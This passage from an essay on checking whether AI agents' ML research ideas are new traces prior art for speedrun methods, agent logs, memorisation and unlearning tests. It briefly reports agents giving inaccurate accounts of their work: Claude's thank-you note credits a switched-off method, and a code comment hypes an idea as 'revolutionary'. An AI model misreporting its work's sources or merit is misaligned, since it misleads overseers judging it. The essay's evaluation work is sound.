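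The reply does not show that AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication algorithm already existed. The 95-multiplication algorithm is not prior art, because it came later and started from AlphaTensor's. The reply does suggest that a simpler search might have reached the same result, which is a reason to doubt that the result needed machine learning.

### Hashing pairs of tokens

In the matrix case, the sources are old and the definitions are exact. Claims about training methods are usually harder to settle, because the nearest sources may be only weeks apart and may exist only as code. For example, METR counts the hashing of neighbouring token pairs as an invention of the speedrun's record 62, while OpenAI says a Parameter Golf contestant added it "from scratch".

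The method gives the model a direct way to recognise pairs of tokens such as "New York". Normally, a language model looks up a list of learned numbers for each token and relies on its attention layers to bring in information from earlier tokens. It could also look up a list for each pair, but a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many to store. So the program computes a hash, a short calculation that turns any pair into a row number in a much smaller table. Many pairs then share a row. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and a table of 4,096 rows, for example, an average of 256 pairs would share each row. The method relies on most of these pairs being too rare to interfere.

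ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, proposed the speedrun's version in a pull request that was merged into the main code on 20 January 2026. The change saved 5.6 seconds, of which its author attributes 5.1 to the hashed pairs and 0.5 to fixing an earlier bug. Training steps fell from 1,765 to 1,600. Parameter Golf opened on 18 March 2026, according to OpenAI's published contest terms, so the speedrun had the method at least 57 days before the entry arrived.

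But the speedrun wasn't first either. METR names two sources, one from 2017 and the DeepSeek design, called Engram, from January 2026. Searching by what the method does turns up older work. In 2016, researchers at Facebook released fastText, a text-classification program that hashes pairs of neighbouring words into a fixed number of rows and learns a list of numbers for each row. In 2011, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues had already trained a neural language model together with a hashed table of word sequences, though their table fed directly into the prediction.

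Engram is the closest match. MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, includes an implementation of it. Engram first merges tokens whose normalised text is the same, then uses a fixed hash to map short sequences of tokens to rows of a table. The model reads these rows while it processes the text.

| Element | fastText (2016) | Engram (January 2026) | Speedrun (20 January 2026) | Parameter Golf (from 18 March 2026) |
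|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes neighbouring items to a row of learned numbers | Yes, for words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feeds the row to a transformer language model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where the row enters | Averaged with the word vectors | At selected layers | At every layer | After a projection to the model's width |

None of the earlier sources in the table discloses the speedrun's version in full, so it passes the test for novelty. It does less well on obviousness, because an experienced contestant who had read about Engram earlier that month could be expected to try a stripped-down version, and the record followed within weeks. The speedrun's contribution was to reduce the idea to pairs, add the result at every layer, and show that this is worthwhile in a training run of under two minutes. That is a useful adaptation, which seems a better description than METR's "invented", since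 both sources METR names come from outside the speedrun.

OpenAI's phrase "from scratch" is harder to defend if it means that the method was new to the world. It may only mean that the contestant hadn't built on an earlier entry in the same contest, which would make it a statement about the benchmark.

SmearGate, the entry's other mechanism, blends each token with the one before it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which was public by 8 October 2025, describes a "Smear Module" that does this. The module computes the strength of the blend from the first 12 numbers of each token's representation, and on average the trained model adds about 7% of the previous token. Dial built it because several attention heads in a transformer tend to attend only to the previous token, and attention is an inefficient way to do that.

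The SmearGate in one Parameter Golf entry may work more like a method in RWKV, an open-source alternative to the transformer, than like the speedrun method that shares the word "smear". unnir's *Record* describes the entry's SmearGate as having 512 parameters, as many as the representation has dimensions. This suggests one fixed weight per dimension instead of a strength that varies from token to token. RWKV uses the same arrangement, which a paper on it described in 2023. A reviewer could easily have found RWKV, because the speedrun's README links to an adaptation of the contest code for it.

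Shared arbitrary details can show that two programs are connected when shared function can't. The speedrun's code multiplies the two token numbers by 36313 and 27191 before combining them, though almost any pair of large odd numbers would work as well. In *Non-record*, a later Parameter Golf entry, fleeb83 extends the method from pairs to triples and uses the same two numbers plus a third, 18731. Two contestants are very unlikely to pick the same pair by chance, so fleeb83's code almost certainly derives from the speedrun's, perhaps through other entries. Showing that the entry OpenAI praised was also a copy would require finding the same constants in its own source code.

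### The examples in *Progress over Points*

Both of those methods had measured gains. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) report that "novel algorithmic ideas" emerged when language models worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, but their evidence is qualitative. They looked through the programs and picked out interesting ones. Their discussion of related work covers benchmarks and doesn't compare the ideas with earlier methods.

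The set-up was an evolutionary search modelled on AlphaEvolve. After the first 20 rounds, the search program prompted the language model twice for each new version, first for a creative idea in plain words and then for the code. OpenAI's o3 produced about 900 versions in 90 rounds. The best ran in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 seconds for the contest's leading code in August 2025. By October the human record had fallen to about 140 seconds.

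Jin and colleagues identify the core of that improvement. The script stored the large weight matrices, which Muon updates, in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, instead of the usual 32 bits. Numbers in this format take half the memory and move faster, but they are less precise. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can represent is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 has no effect after rounding. People who train in low precision therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights.

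Earlier entries in the README's history come close to this method. Record 10, from November 2024, introduced bfloat16 for activations, the intermediate results of the model. Muon already ran its matrix iteration in bfloat16. In April 2025, a record on the contest's track for a larger model introduced what Trendshift's copy lists as "mixed precision Muon". None of these entries clearly states that the weights themselves are in 16 bits, but a reviewer would have to read the April code to rule out that they were.

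The most interesting source is Dial's October account, which gives a reason against the change. Dial writes that the contestants moved several other parts to bfloat16 but left the attention and feed-forward weights in 32 bits, because the loss was more sensitive to them. o3's script converted those same weights. Patent lawyers would call this "teaching away", meaning that an earlier source discourages the change, and it counts in the script's favour if the gain is real. It is also a reason to recheck the gain. The script's reported loss was 3.280, right at the limit, compared with 3.2797 for the code it replaced.

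The two ideas that Jin and colleagues single out as interesting came from other models, and searching for each element separately makes them look less new. GPT-5 proposed a change to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of earlier text. Normally, every attention head reads the same blocks of that stretch. In GPT-5's version, all heads share a small core of blocks, and the program assigns the remaining blocks to the heads in turn. Together the heads still cover the whole stretch, with much less computation.

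OpenAI's Sparse Transformer had already given different attention heads different patterns in 2019. Microsoft's April 2024 technical report on its Phi-3 models is a closer match. It describes a design for one of the models in which every head reads the most recent blocks, and each head also reads a different, regularly spaced selection of the older ones, so that the heads together cover the text. This design has nearly every element of GPT-5's version. GPT-5's version may differ in which blocks all the heads read, but it doesn't seem to be a new method.

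This case also shows that a search by name can miss earlier versions of a method and can turn up different methods with similar names. Jin and colleagues say that the heads attend to complementary "stripes" of blocks. A search for "striped attention" finds a 2023 method that distributes tokens evenly among several GPUs so that none sits idle. Both methods assign items in turn, but the 2023 method leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

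Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed a block that predicts how difficult each token is and sends it down one of five paths, ranging from skipping the block to full attention. A comment in the code calls the predictor a "revolutionary idea". Google researchers had already published the main elements. CoLT5, from 2023, sends all tokens through a light path and also sends the important ones through a heavy path, in both attention and feed-forward layers. Mixture-of-Depths, from 2024, uses a learned router to decide which tokens skip a block.

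No single source seems to contain all of Gemini's block, which also has a memory for tokens and a learned budget for computation. On a strict reading, it passes the test for novelty. But one of its less familiar elements looks like a mistake. In the code, the predictor averages over the whole sequence before it evaluates each token. Later text can therefore influence how the model treats earlier text, even though the model should predict each token from the ones before it. Mixture-of-Depths addresses a version of this problem by adding a way to make the decision without looking ahead.

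Jin and colleagues concede that the ideas are "not groundbreaking by themselves". They report that both run without errors, but they don't report that either made training faster. The two examples would therefore be weak evidence of discovery even if the earlier papers didn't exist, because a language model can write unusual code that runs but doesn't help.

### Searching with language models

Reviewers increasingly leave this slow searching to language models, which have the advantage of recognising the same idea in different words. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. "Open" on his site meant only that he wasn't aware of a solution. The example shows how useful models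 can be for literature search, even though the claim of discovery was wrong.

Tools that search by keyword do much worse. When Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated Sakana AI's AI Scientist in 2025, they found that its novelty check had accepted well-known ideas as new. One was micro-batching, or splitting each batch of training data into smaller pieces, which most people who train large models do routinely.

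Also in 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by language models. The experts judged that 24% either matched an earlier paper's method step for step or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed these cases. In separate tests, automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching borrowed ideas. People who review a proposal for its merits may miss such overlaps because, unlike these experts, they usually aren't told to look for similarities. Current models probably search better than the older systems tested, but the detectors' poor results are still a reason not to rely on a tool that nobody has tested on the field in question.

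A failed search is the most dangerous result because people tend to report it as a finding. Mossel describes how the model reports only that it couldn't find the result by searching, and the user then declares the result new. Mossel gives no figures for how often this happens, but a simple calculation shows how much a failed search can mislead.

Suppose that 70 of 100 methods submitted as new have a precedent. A tool finds the precedent for 80% of those 70 and reports a false match for 10% of the 30 methods that really are new. It then reports no match for 41 methods, of which 27 are new and 14 (34%) are old. If the tool finds only half the precedents, most of the methods with no match, 56%, are old.

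In this example, the tool also produces three false matches, but these do less harm than a missed source. A reviewer can look up each one and find that it describes something else or doesn't exist. Mossel notes that models often invent references when users ask for them. Because a reviewer can't check a source the tool missed, it makes sense to ask for many candidates, including doubtful ones, and discard the bad ones by hand.

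Repeating a search helps less than it seems to, because a model that missed a source once will often miss it again for the same reason. A different approach is more useful, such as checking the work that the closest source cites and the work that cites it, or asking a specialist. A specialist in matrix multiplication would have asked immediately whether AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices assumed that the entries commute.

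A reviewer can also test a tool on methods whose history is already known before trusting it. For example, the reviewer could describe Winograd's identity without his name, or the hashed token pairs without the word "hash", and see whether the tool finds the 1968 paper and fastText. The descriptions should avoid the terms the sources use, since an agent's report of its own invention will often avoid them too. If the tool finds 16 of 20 sources, its estimated success rate is 80%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

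## Tracing where the AI got the idea

Finding an earlier version of a method doesn't show that the agent took the idea from it. The agent may have copied the method, remembered it from training, or worked it out independently, and only the last would be strong evidence of its abilities.

An idea in an agent's entry can come from the model's training text, material the agent read during the run, people, or the agent's own experiments. Most entries combine ideas from all four, so a reviewer has to trace each important component separately.

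| Possible source | How to test for it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Compare the idea's publication date with the model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training text. Question the model about the idea with its tools switched off. | Knowledge that the model uses but doesn't state |
| Reading during the run | Find out from the logs when the idea first appeared in something the agent opened. Repeat the run offline. | Ideas the model knew before it read about them |
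| Human direction | Read the prompts, the rules and every message from the staff. Repeat the run without the hints. | Decisions that people made outside the logs |
| The agent's own experiments | Check whether a logged result led to the change. | Published ideas that the experiment only confirmed |

### What the agents read in May 2026

The material an AI read is the easiest source of its ideas to trace if the developers publish full logs, as Prime Intellect did for its May 2026 experiment. Codex and Claude Code completed roughly 10,000 runs using around 14,000 GPU-hours, and Claude Code's 2,930-step entry beat the best human one by 60 steps. Both agents could open the files of past records, current pull requests and their own notes. Codex mostly read the local record files and its own results, while Claude Code read proportionally more of other people's pull requests and code.

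Prime Intellect traced three variants of the optimiser Muon through the logs. For each one, it noted when the idea first appeared in something the agent could see, when the agent listed it as something to try, and when the agent first ran it. The order can rule out that the agent got the idea from reading, if the agent ran it before opening any source that contained it. If the agent opened such a source first, it most likely got the idea there, although the model might already have known it.

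All three variants change Muon's update step, the matrix iteration that pushes singular values towards 1:

- **NorMuon** rescales the rows of the matrix after the iteration. Codex got it from a subagent, a second copy of the model that it had sent to do research, and tried it early. Claude Code found it about 14.6 hours into its run, when it read the scripts of two other speedrun tracks and listed four tricks from them. It tried a cheaper trick first and left NorMuon in a backlog for several hours.
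- **MuonEq** rescales before the iteration instead. Claude Code learned of it from a subagent that had been reading public pull requests. Codex first ran it about 74 hours after its first NorMuon run, although the two ideas are nearly the same.
- **Contra-Muon** came from a pull request by a contributor called nilin. Claude Code found it only after it had stopped working and the staff had restarted it. The restarted agent downloaded the pull request and two of nilin's code repositories.

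So all three variants were human work that the agents found in public code or through their subagents. The agents chose what to combine and which settings to use. Neither agent reliably checked for new pull requests during a run, and Prime Intellect concluded that its agents needed the latest human records to keep improving.

The agents also learned from each other. In the first session, each wrote down its most promising directions for the other. By then Claude Code had got down to 3,100 steps and Codex to 3,296. In the next session, both started with the other's earlier work and finished at 3,040 and 3,037 steps. Both were then using a schedule for Muon's momentum, a lower learning rate for the attention layers, and MuonEq. A reviewer who read only the log of Codex's second session could easily credit Codex with ideas that were already in the files it started from.

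Arbitrary numbers can reveal this kind of inheritance, as they did for the hashed token pairs in Parameter Golf. In the last session, both agents' best recipes used 0.3825 as the minimum size of an update relative to the weights. Two separate searches are unlikely to arrive at the same four digits, so one agent probably copied the value from the other, or both took it from the same human entry.

Asking the agent where it got an idea is less reliable. Prime Intellect had both models write thank-you messages to the contestants. In its message, Claude called nilin's work on Contra-Muon, Soft-Muon and radial damping the backbone of its last recipe. That recipe does use Contra-Muon and radial damping, but Soft-Muon is switched off. The message is a useful list of sources to look up, but only the code shows which ones contributed to the final entry.

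### The run that required new ideas

Prime Intellect added its novelty check between the first and second sessions, to find out what the agents could do without borrowing. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

The obvious explanation is that the agents' success depended on other people's ideas, but they may also have tested their own ideas badly. They often failed to retune the learning rate for a new optimiser, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Such careless testing favours published methods, which usually come with settings that work, over new ideas, which have none. The failed run is therefore good evidence that these agents couldn't turn new ideas into gains, but weaker evidence that all the ideas were bad.

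### What people contributed

Human direction ranges from naming a technique to telling an agent to carry on. Prime Intellect's staff intervened roughly 100 times in the May experiment, and the company describes no case in which they proposed an optimiser. But they sometimes told an agent to stop concentrating on one method, which steers the search even if nobody suggests an alternative. Early on, they also had to remind the agents to keep improving on each new record and not stop after beating 3,500 steps. The instructions had said this from the start, but Prime Intellect thinks the reminder mattered a lot.

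A message with no technical content can still affect which ideas an agent finds, as happened with Contra-Muon. Claude Code spent about 22 hours of its first session idle because it kept deciding that it had finished. The restart gave it no information about optimisers, but afterwards it looked at the pull requests again and found the idea. A fair account would credit nilin with the idea, the agent with finding and adapting it, and the staff with keeping the agent going.

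Prompts can also contain more guidance than their authors intend. Prime Intellect gave the agents an example of how they might organise their notes, and the agents copied it almost exactly, leaving some folders empty. An example of a "possible" improvement in a prompt could influence the research in the same way. A reviewer should therefore read the example files as well as the prompt. If the key idea appears in either, a few runs without that passage would show whether the agent can find the idea alone.

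### The August runs without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that its agents had lacked ideas in May because they concentrated on existing pull requests. It therefore cut off internet access for the 153 runs, with 18 models, that it reported in August. Each agent received the training script, a rulebook and one short instruction. Each agent could learn from the files that a better method existed, but not what it was.

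Claude Fable 5 got the step count down to 2,726, well below the best result of the May experiment. Claude Opus 5 got it down to 2,920, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to 2,930. The models therefore did not need access to current pull requests to get results this good. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and judged all the winning techniques to be similar to published ones. These techniques included better ways of rescaling the optimiser's updates, limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training.

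Cutting the connection rules out copying from a pull request, a paper or another agent during the run, provided that the barrier holds. It leaves several other routes open:

- The model still has everything it learned in training, including papers on optimisers.
- The starting script contains Muon, so the agent doesn't have to discover it.
- The agent can read the installed Python libraries, which may include published methods.
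- The agent still needs a connection to the language model. Some providers run web searches on their own servers, so a reviewer should check that nobody left this feature on.

Comparing the two experiments does not show how much reading helped. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, got down to about 2,950 steps in May but only to 3,234 in August. However, the May agent had far more time and also had Claude Code's files, and the August test was stricter. Before it saw Claude Code's work in May, Codex had got down only to 3,296 steps, even with internet access. Measuring the effect of reading alone would require running the same model several times online and several times offline, with the same budget and starting files.

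The dates are better evidence of how Fable 5 got its result. In mid-May 2026 the best entry needed 2,930 steps, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Unless somebody published a much better recipe in the weeks between, the model can't have memorised a complete 2,726-step entry. It could still have known every technique involved, because reading about a technique such as weight averaging is enough for a model to try it.

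Almost every model found the same winning ideas. They may all have learned them from the same papers, or the task may have only a few good solutions that any competent search would find. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could choose a recently published technique from the winning solutions and compare models with training cutoffs before and after its publication. If only the models with later cutoffs used it, they probably learned it from the publication. Prime Intellect's models had different cutoffs, but they also differed greatly in general ability, so simply comparing their scores wouldn't settle the question.

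Prime Intellect also gave some agents a tool for searching papers, and found that agents without it were slightly more creative. It says it can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the speedrun or from a limit of the models. The speedrun rewards small, quick gains, so an agent has little reason to spend days on an unfamiliar idea when there are published ones left to try.

### What the agents' own experiments added

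A change comes from an agent's own experiments if a result in the log gave the agent a reason to make it. METR describes a clear case in which GPT-5.5 timed individual training steps, saw that loading data was slowing them down, and rewrote the program that loads it. METR credits this change with saving about 0.4% of the training time. People often speed up data loading in similar ways, so the technique isn't necessarily new, but the agent discovered for itself that this script needed it.

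Prime Intellect's August logs contain an example of an idea that probably came from training data and a repair that came from experiment. Kimi K3 wrote its own version of SOAP, an optimiser that repeatedly changes the coordinates in which it calculates its updates. Kimi K3 had no internet access, so it must have known SOAP from its training data or, less probably, found it in an installed library. The first training run with its version of SOAP ended at a loss of 4.788, far worse than the roughly 3.31 it got with Muon.

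The agent then built a small artificial problem to study the failure with little compute. After 400 steps, its SOAP implementation still had an error of 0.789, while plain gradient descent had reduced the error to 0.008. The agent found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error fastest. Whenever the coordinates changed, its code also rotated the running average of squared gradients as if it were an ordinary vector. The agent changed the code to rebuild this average in the new coordinates. In a new training run, the loss fell to 3.571, which was still worse than Muon's, so the agent dropped SOAP.

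This debugging required more than reciting code, but it added nothing to public knowledge about optimisers. The result also shouldn't count against SOAP, because Claude Code's 2,930-step entry in May used SOAP successfully for part of the model.

An experiment can also lead an agent back to a published idea. Kimi K3 searched numerically for better coefficients in Muon's iteration and found a set that brought the singular values within 0.1% of 1 in precise arithmetic. But contestants on another speedrun track already used improved coefficients called Polar Express. Kimi K3's set also raised the training loss slightly, from 3.2868 to 3.2890, so the agent rejected it.

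Agents reliably learn about a particular recipe from their own experiments. After other parts of its recipe had changed, Opus 5 retested a setting it had already tuned and set a new record. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helpful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. These results are new findings about one script, even though every part came from elsewhere. Nobody could have looked them up, because they depend on the exact combination of parts the agent had assembled.

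### What the models remembered

In 2025, the question was whether agents could reproduce known improvements at all. Zhao, Magka and colleagues designed their *Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* to test this. They gave an agent the script of one record and asked it to match the next, with or without hints in the form of pseudocode, a written description or a short paper. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

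share recovered = (tᵢ − t_agent) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁),

where tᵢ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, tᵢ₊₁ the time of the next record, and t_agent the agent's time. For example, an agent that started from record 2 and reached 28.0 minutes would recover (31.4 − 28.0) / (31.4 − 24.9) = 52% of the speedup that Muon brought in record 3.

An agent that reached 28.0 minutes would get the same score whether it invented something like Muon, remembered Muon, or tuned the learning rate. This ambiguity mattered less in 2025, because the agents struggled even when the hints described the answer. A current model has probably read descriptions of every record in the benchmark, so a high score without hints would now be hard to interpret.

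METR encountered this problem when it started agents from record 12, from November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with the one that had set record 14. It later added a low-precision output layer, the change behind record 19, which it also described as known. When METR asked directly about recent records, both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 named several from after record 12.

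GPT-5.5 never wrote that it remembered anything, but some of its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24, and METR found it hard to prove that they didn't come from memory. A reviewer who searched only for statements about remembering, like Opus 4.7's, would have cleared GPT-5.5 too easily. METR left all the runs that started from record 12 out of its main results and began new runs from record 78.

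Record 78 was later than the training cutoff of every model METR tested except Opus 4.8, whose cutoff was May 2026. METR asked the models about records after 78, and none, including Opus 4.8, showed any knowledge of those records. This makes it unlikely that the agents copied later records, but it doesn't show that they invented their improvements, because they could still draw on earlier published work. For example, one of GPT-5.5's better changes used a running average of the output layer's weights, and weight averaging is a standard technique.

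Asking a model to name records is also a fairly weak test of memory, since people and models often recognise things they can't recall. A more sensitive test would be to pair each real record with an equally plausible invented one and ask the model to pick the real one. A model with no memory of the records would get about half right, and would get 15 or more out of 20 only about 2% of the time. The tester should first check that a model can't spot the invented records by their style, for example by trying the test on a model with a much earlier training cutoff.

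A model could also have learned from the contest without reading about it. Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good results, and this can continue after the training cutoff. If a developer used the speedrun as such a task, the model could have learned from its own attempts which changes work. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on NanoGPT.

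### Making a model forget

The ideal test would be to retrain the model from scratch without any text about the idea and see whether it still came up with the idea. This would cost far too much for a large model. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper substitute called unlearning, in which an existing model is trained further so that it stops revealing particular knowledge.

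They chose 20 classic algorithms and three models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters. For each pair of model and algorithm, they trained the model to forget the algorithm by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about it, and used other examples to preserve the model's general skills. They then gave the model a programming problem that called for the forgotten algorithm, with a time limit that ruled out slow solutions. The model could run code and received comments on failed attempts. It made 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step explanation.

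Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length before answering could solve almost all of these problems. The algorithms the models recovered tended to be simple. Comments on failed attempts raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but it still recovered only ten of the 20 algorithms.

The results for Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three models, show why unlearning is an imperfect test. Before unlearning, the model scored 82.2% on a separate set of competition maths problems.

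| Forgotten algorithm | Test questions that revealed no knowledge of it | Maths score afterwards | Recovered without hints | Recovered with step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 73.8% | 67.8% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 94.0% | 71.1% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Hungarian (assigning workers to jobs) | 95.0% | 53.3% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler (data compression) | 97.0% | 45.6% | 0% | 48.4% |

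After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, the model still showed knowledge of it on about a quarter of the test questions, so its high recovery rate for that algorithm may come from leftover memory. For the algorithms in the last two rows, unlearning also seriously damaged the model's maths ability. The model may have failed to recover them because it had become worse at reasoning in general.

Strassen's algorithm gives the clearest result. The model kept most of its maths ability and could usually write the algorithm when someone explained the steps, but it never found the steps itself. This suggests it lacked the idea rather than the skill to implement it.

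Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder intervention that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They prevented four models, including two larger ones with around 30 billion parameters, from writing the algorithm's name while they worked. This lowered the success rate by 19–39%, so the name evidently helps a model retrieve the algorithm. But on average the models still solved problems for 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8% before, so they could still retrieve most of the algorithms without the name. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent worked something out from scratch just because its log never mentions the published name.

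They treat the success rate after unlearning as a rough upper limit on a model's ability to invent such algorithms, since some memory may remain. That holds only if unlearning hasn't damaged other abilities the model needs. The models were also small and had limited attempts, while the agents that set speedrun records are far more capable and run thousands of experiments. The study shows that strong performance on a familiar problem can depend heavily on memory, but it can't show how much Fable 5's result depended on it.

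### Can anyone rule out memory?

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that their system did more than reproduce algorithms from its training data. They used AlphaEvolve with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to write search programs for games. These programs simulate many possible continuations and must divide the simulations between moves that look good and moves they have hardly tried. The researchers started from a minimal program and didn't give the model the source code of AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go) or of similar open-source programs. Five separate runs produced different mechanisms, whereas simple recitation might have produced the same one each time.

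Withholding the source code rules out copying it during the run, but Gemini had very probably read about AlphaZero in training. The differences between the runs show that the model wasn't reciting one complete program, though it could still have remembered different parts each time. In fact, the program from the fifth run gives extra weight to less-explored moves with the formula

c(N) = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652),

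where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position. This is AlphaZero's published formula, with the same two constants, 1.25 and 19,652. Nobody would arrive at 19,652 by chance. Either the model remembered it or the constant was in code that Li and colleagues supplied, and in neither case did the run invent this part.

The fourth run used 1.25 + 0.5 × ln((N + 50) / 50), multiplied by the range of possible scores. This has the same general shape as AlphaZero's formula but different constants, so it looks like an adaptation. The run's rule for updating the estimated value of a move is further from AlphaZero's, because it gives recent simulations more weight than a plain average would. Li and colleagues connect this rule to an established statistical method and describe the evolved programs as new combinations of basic search principles. The code supports that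 description much better than a claim that the system worked without remembered ideas.

In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) is more cautious about a similar question in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Baek prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol once for an algorithm for each of ten classes of problem, such as deciding how much stock to order. In every class, the algorithm on average beat or came within 0.1% of the best method in the papers that supplied the test problems. Baek says it is impossible to separate the model's skill from its knowledge of the literature, because nobody can test the same model trained without that literature.

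The two algorithms that Baek examined closely both build on published ideas. One extends a known rule for ordering stock by adding a term for how uncertain the future stock level is. The other is a variant of a 2005 rule for deciding which queue to serve next. Baek also found a published stock-ordering rule that resembles the model's but that the original papers hadn't tested. The model may have beaten those papers' methods partly by using a good idea that the papers had left out.

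Performance improved sharply between GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026. The 2005 queueing rule was public long before OpenAI trained either model, so access to the literature alone can't explain the difference. The newer model must be better at recalling the relevant ideas, adapting them, or both. Baek leaves open whether a model would do as well on problems that have no established algorithms. Even there, it could still draw on general techniques such as greedy search and local improvement.

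## Testing whether the improvement works elsewhere

You can't judge whether a method will work outside the contest by whether it is new. Station, an AI research system from Dualverse AI, found that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of the script's settings. According to METR, human contestants had missed this bug for months. The discovery was new, but it only helps people who use that script. Record 12 came mostly from switching to FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers had just released. The contestant's own contribution was small, but the switch cut the record time by 30%, and FlexAttention also speeds up many other models.

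Whether a new method works elsewhere still affects how much it matters, because calling it a method implies that other people can apply it, and they can't apply a gain that exists in only one script.

### Running the test

To test whether an improvement transfers, a reviewer freezes the change and measures it again under conditions the agent never optimised it for. At first, it is best to vary one condition at a time, because otherwise a failure has too many possible causes.

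| What to vary | Test for a speedrun entry | Example of a gain that might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Train models with 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters | A learning rate that suits only the small model |
| Amount of text | Continue well below a loss of 3.28 | A shortcut that helps only early in training |
| Kind of text | Use computer code or another language | A lookup table of phrases common on English web pages |
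| Architecture | Use a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters | A better starting weight for a skip connection that the other model lacks |
| Hardware | Use an older GPU, or only one | Faster 8-bit arithmetic, which older GPUs don't support |

The reviewer has to retune both the old and the new version under each condition, because poorly chosen settings can make a steady gain seem to shrink with scale.

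The gain should be a ratio:

g = (computing power the old version needs to reach a given loss) / (computing power the new version needs to reach it).

A difference in loss is harder to compare across model sizes. By the rule of thumb that Qiu and colleagues use, a 1% change in loss corresponds to about a 20% change in computing power. A drop of 0.01 therefore corresponds to about 6% of the computing power when the loss is 3.28, but nearly 9% for a larger model with a loss of 2.3.

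The next step is to plot g against model size on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that g is 1.30 at 100 million parameters, 1.24 at 316 million and 1.18 at 1 billion. A straight line through these points reaches 1, meaning no gain, at about 32 billion parameters. If each value of g has a standard error of 0.03, the gain is probably shrinking, but the slope is so uncertain that the line could reach 1 at 5 billion parameters or at a size far beyond any existing model.

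Testing larger models as well would help, but training a model with ten times as many parameters takes about a hundred times as much computing power if the training text grows in proportion. Most of the repeated runs therefore have to use small models, with only one or two runs at the largest size.

### Speedrun methods on larger models

Contestants have already run a version of this test on the speedrun's medium track, where they train a model with about 350 million parameters to a loss of 2.92. According to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, most of the progress there came from scaling up the main track's changes, essentially in one step. The article's training curves show similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger ones for the small model, so the recipe as a whole seems to work even when the model is twelve times larger.

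Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to scale. The article calls tricks that work only at one size, such as particular learning-rate adjustments, "scale-specific". A reviewer with measurements at only two sizes couldn't tell such a trick from a gain that shrinks steadily as size increases.

Karpathy's nanochat project is a harder test because it uses different code and its target is a benchmark score instead of a loss. A run has to beat GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of language ability. In the January 2026 note that Willison reproduces, Karpathy reports doing this in 3.04 hours for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original training run in 2019. He says many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun.

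That is roughly a 600-fold reduction, but only part of it came from the speedrun. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that computing power became about ten times cheaper between 2019 and 2024, and that better training data and better use of it accounted for another factor of three. This leaves a factor of about 20 for everything else, including improvements that Karpathy adopted from elsewhere.

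A change should also keep working when the recipe around it changes. In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 gained about 1.4% by storing the speedrun's large weight matrices in 16 bits. Contestants had reasons at the time to think this would hurt, but they later made the same change in a record that cut the time from 113.6 seconds to 112.7. That record included several other optimiser changes, so we can't tell how much of the 0.8% gain came from the 16-bit weights. The record still makes it more plausible that o3's gain was real. There is no evidence that the contestants took the idea from o3.

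### How Muon spread

Among the speedrun's methods, Muon has the strongest evidence of transfer, and people invented it without an AI agent. It evens out the strong and weak directions in an optimiser's update. If an update matrix has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary step moves the layer a hundred times as far in the strongest direction as in the weakest. Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration brings all three values close to 1, so the layer moves about equally far in each direction. Muon's inventors suggest that this helps because weak directions can still matter for learning.

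The optimiser Shampoo, which Google researchers published in 2018, already came close to this. Shampoo rescales an update matrix G from both sides, using running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG. If one leaves out the running sums and uses only the current G = UΣVᵀ, the result is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2) · Σ · Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ.

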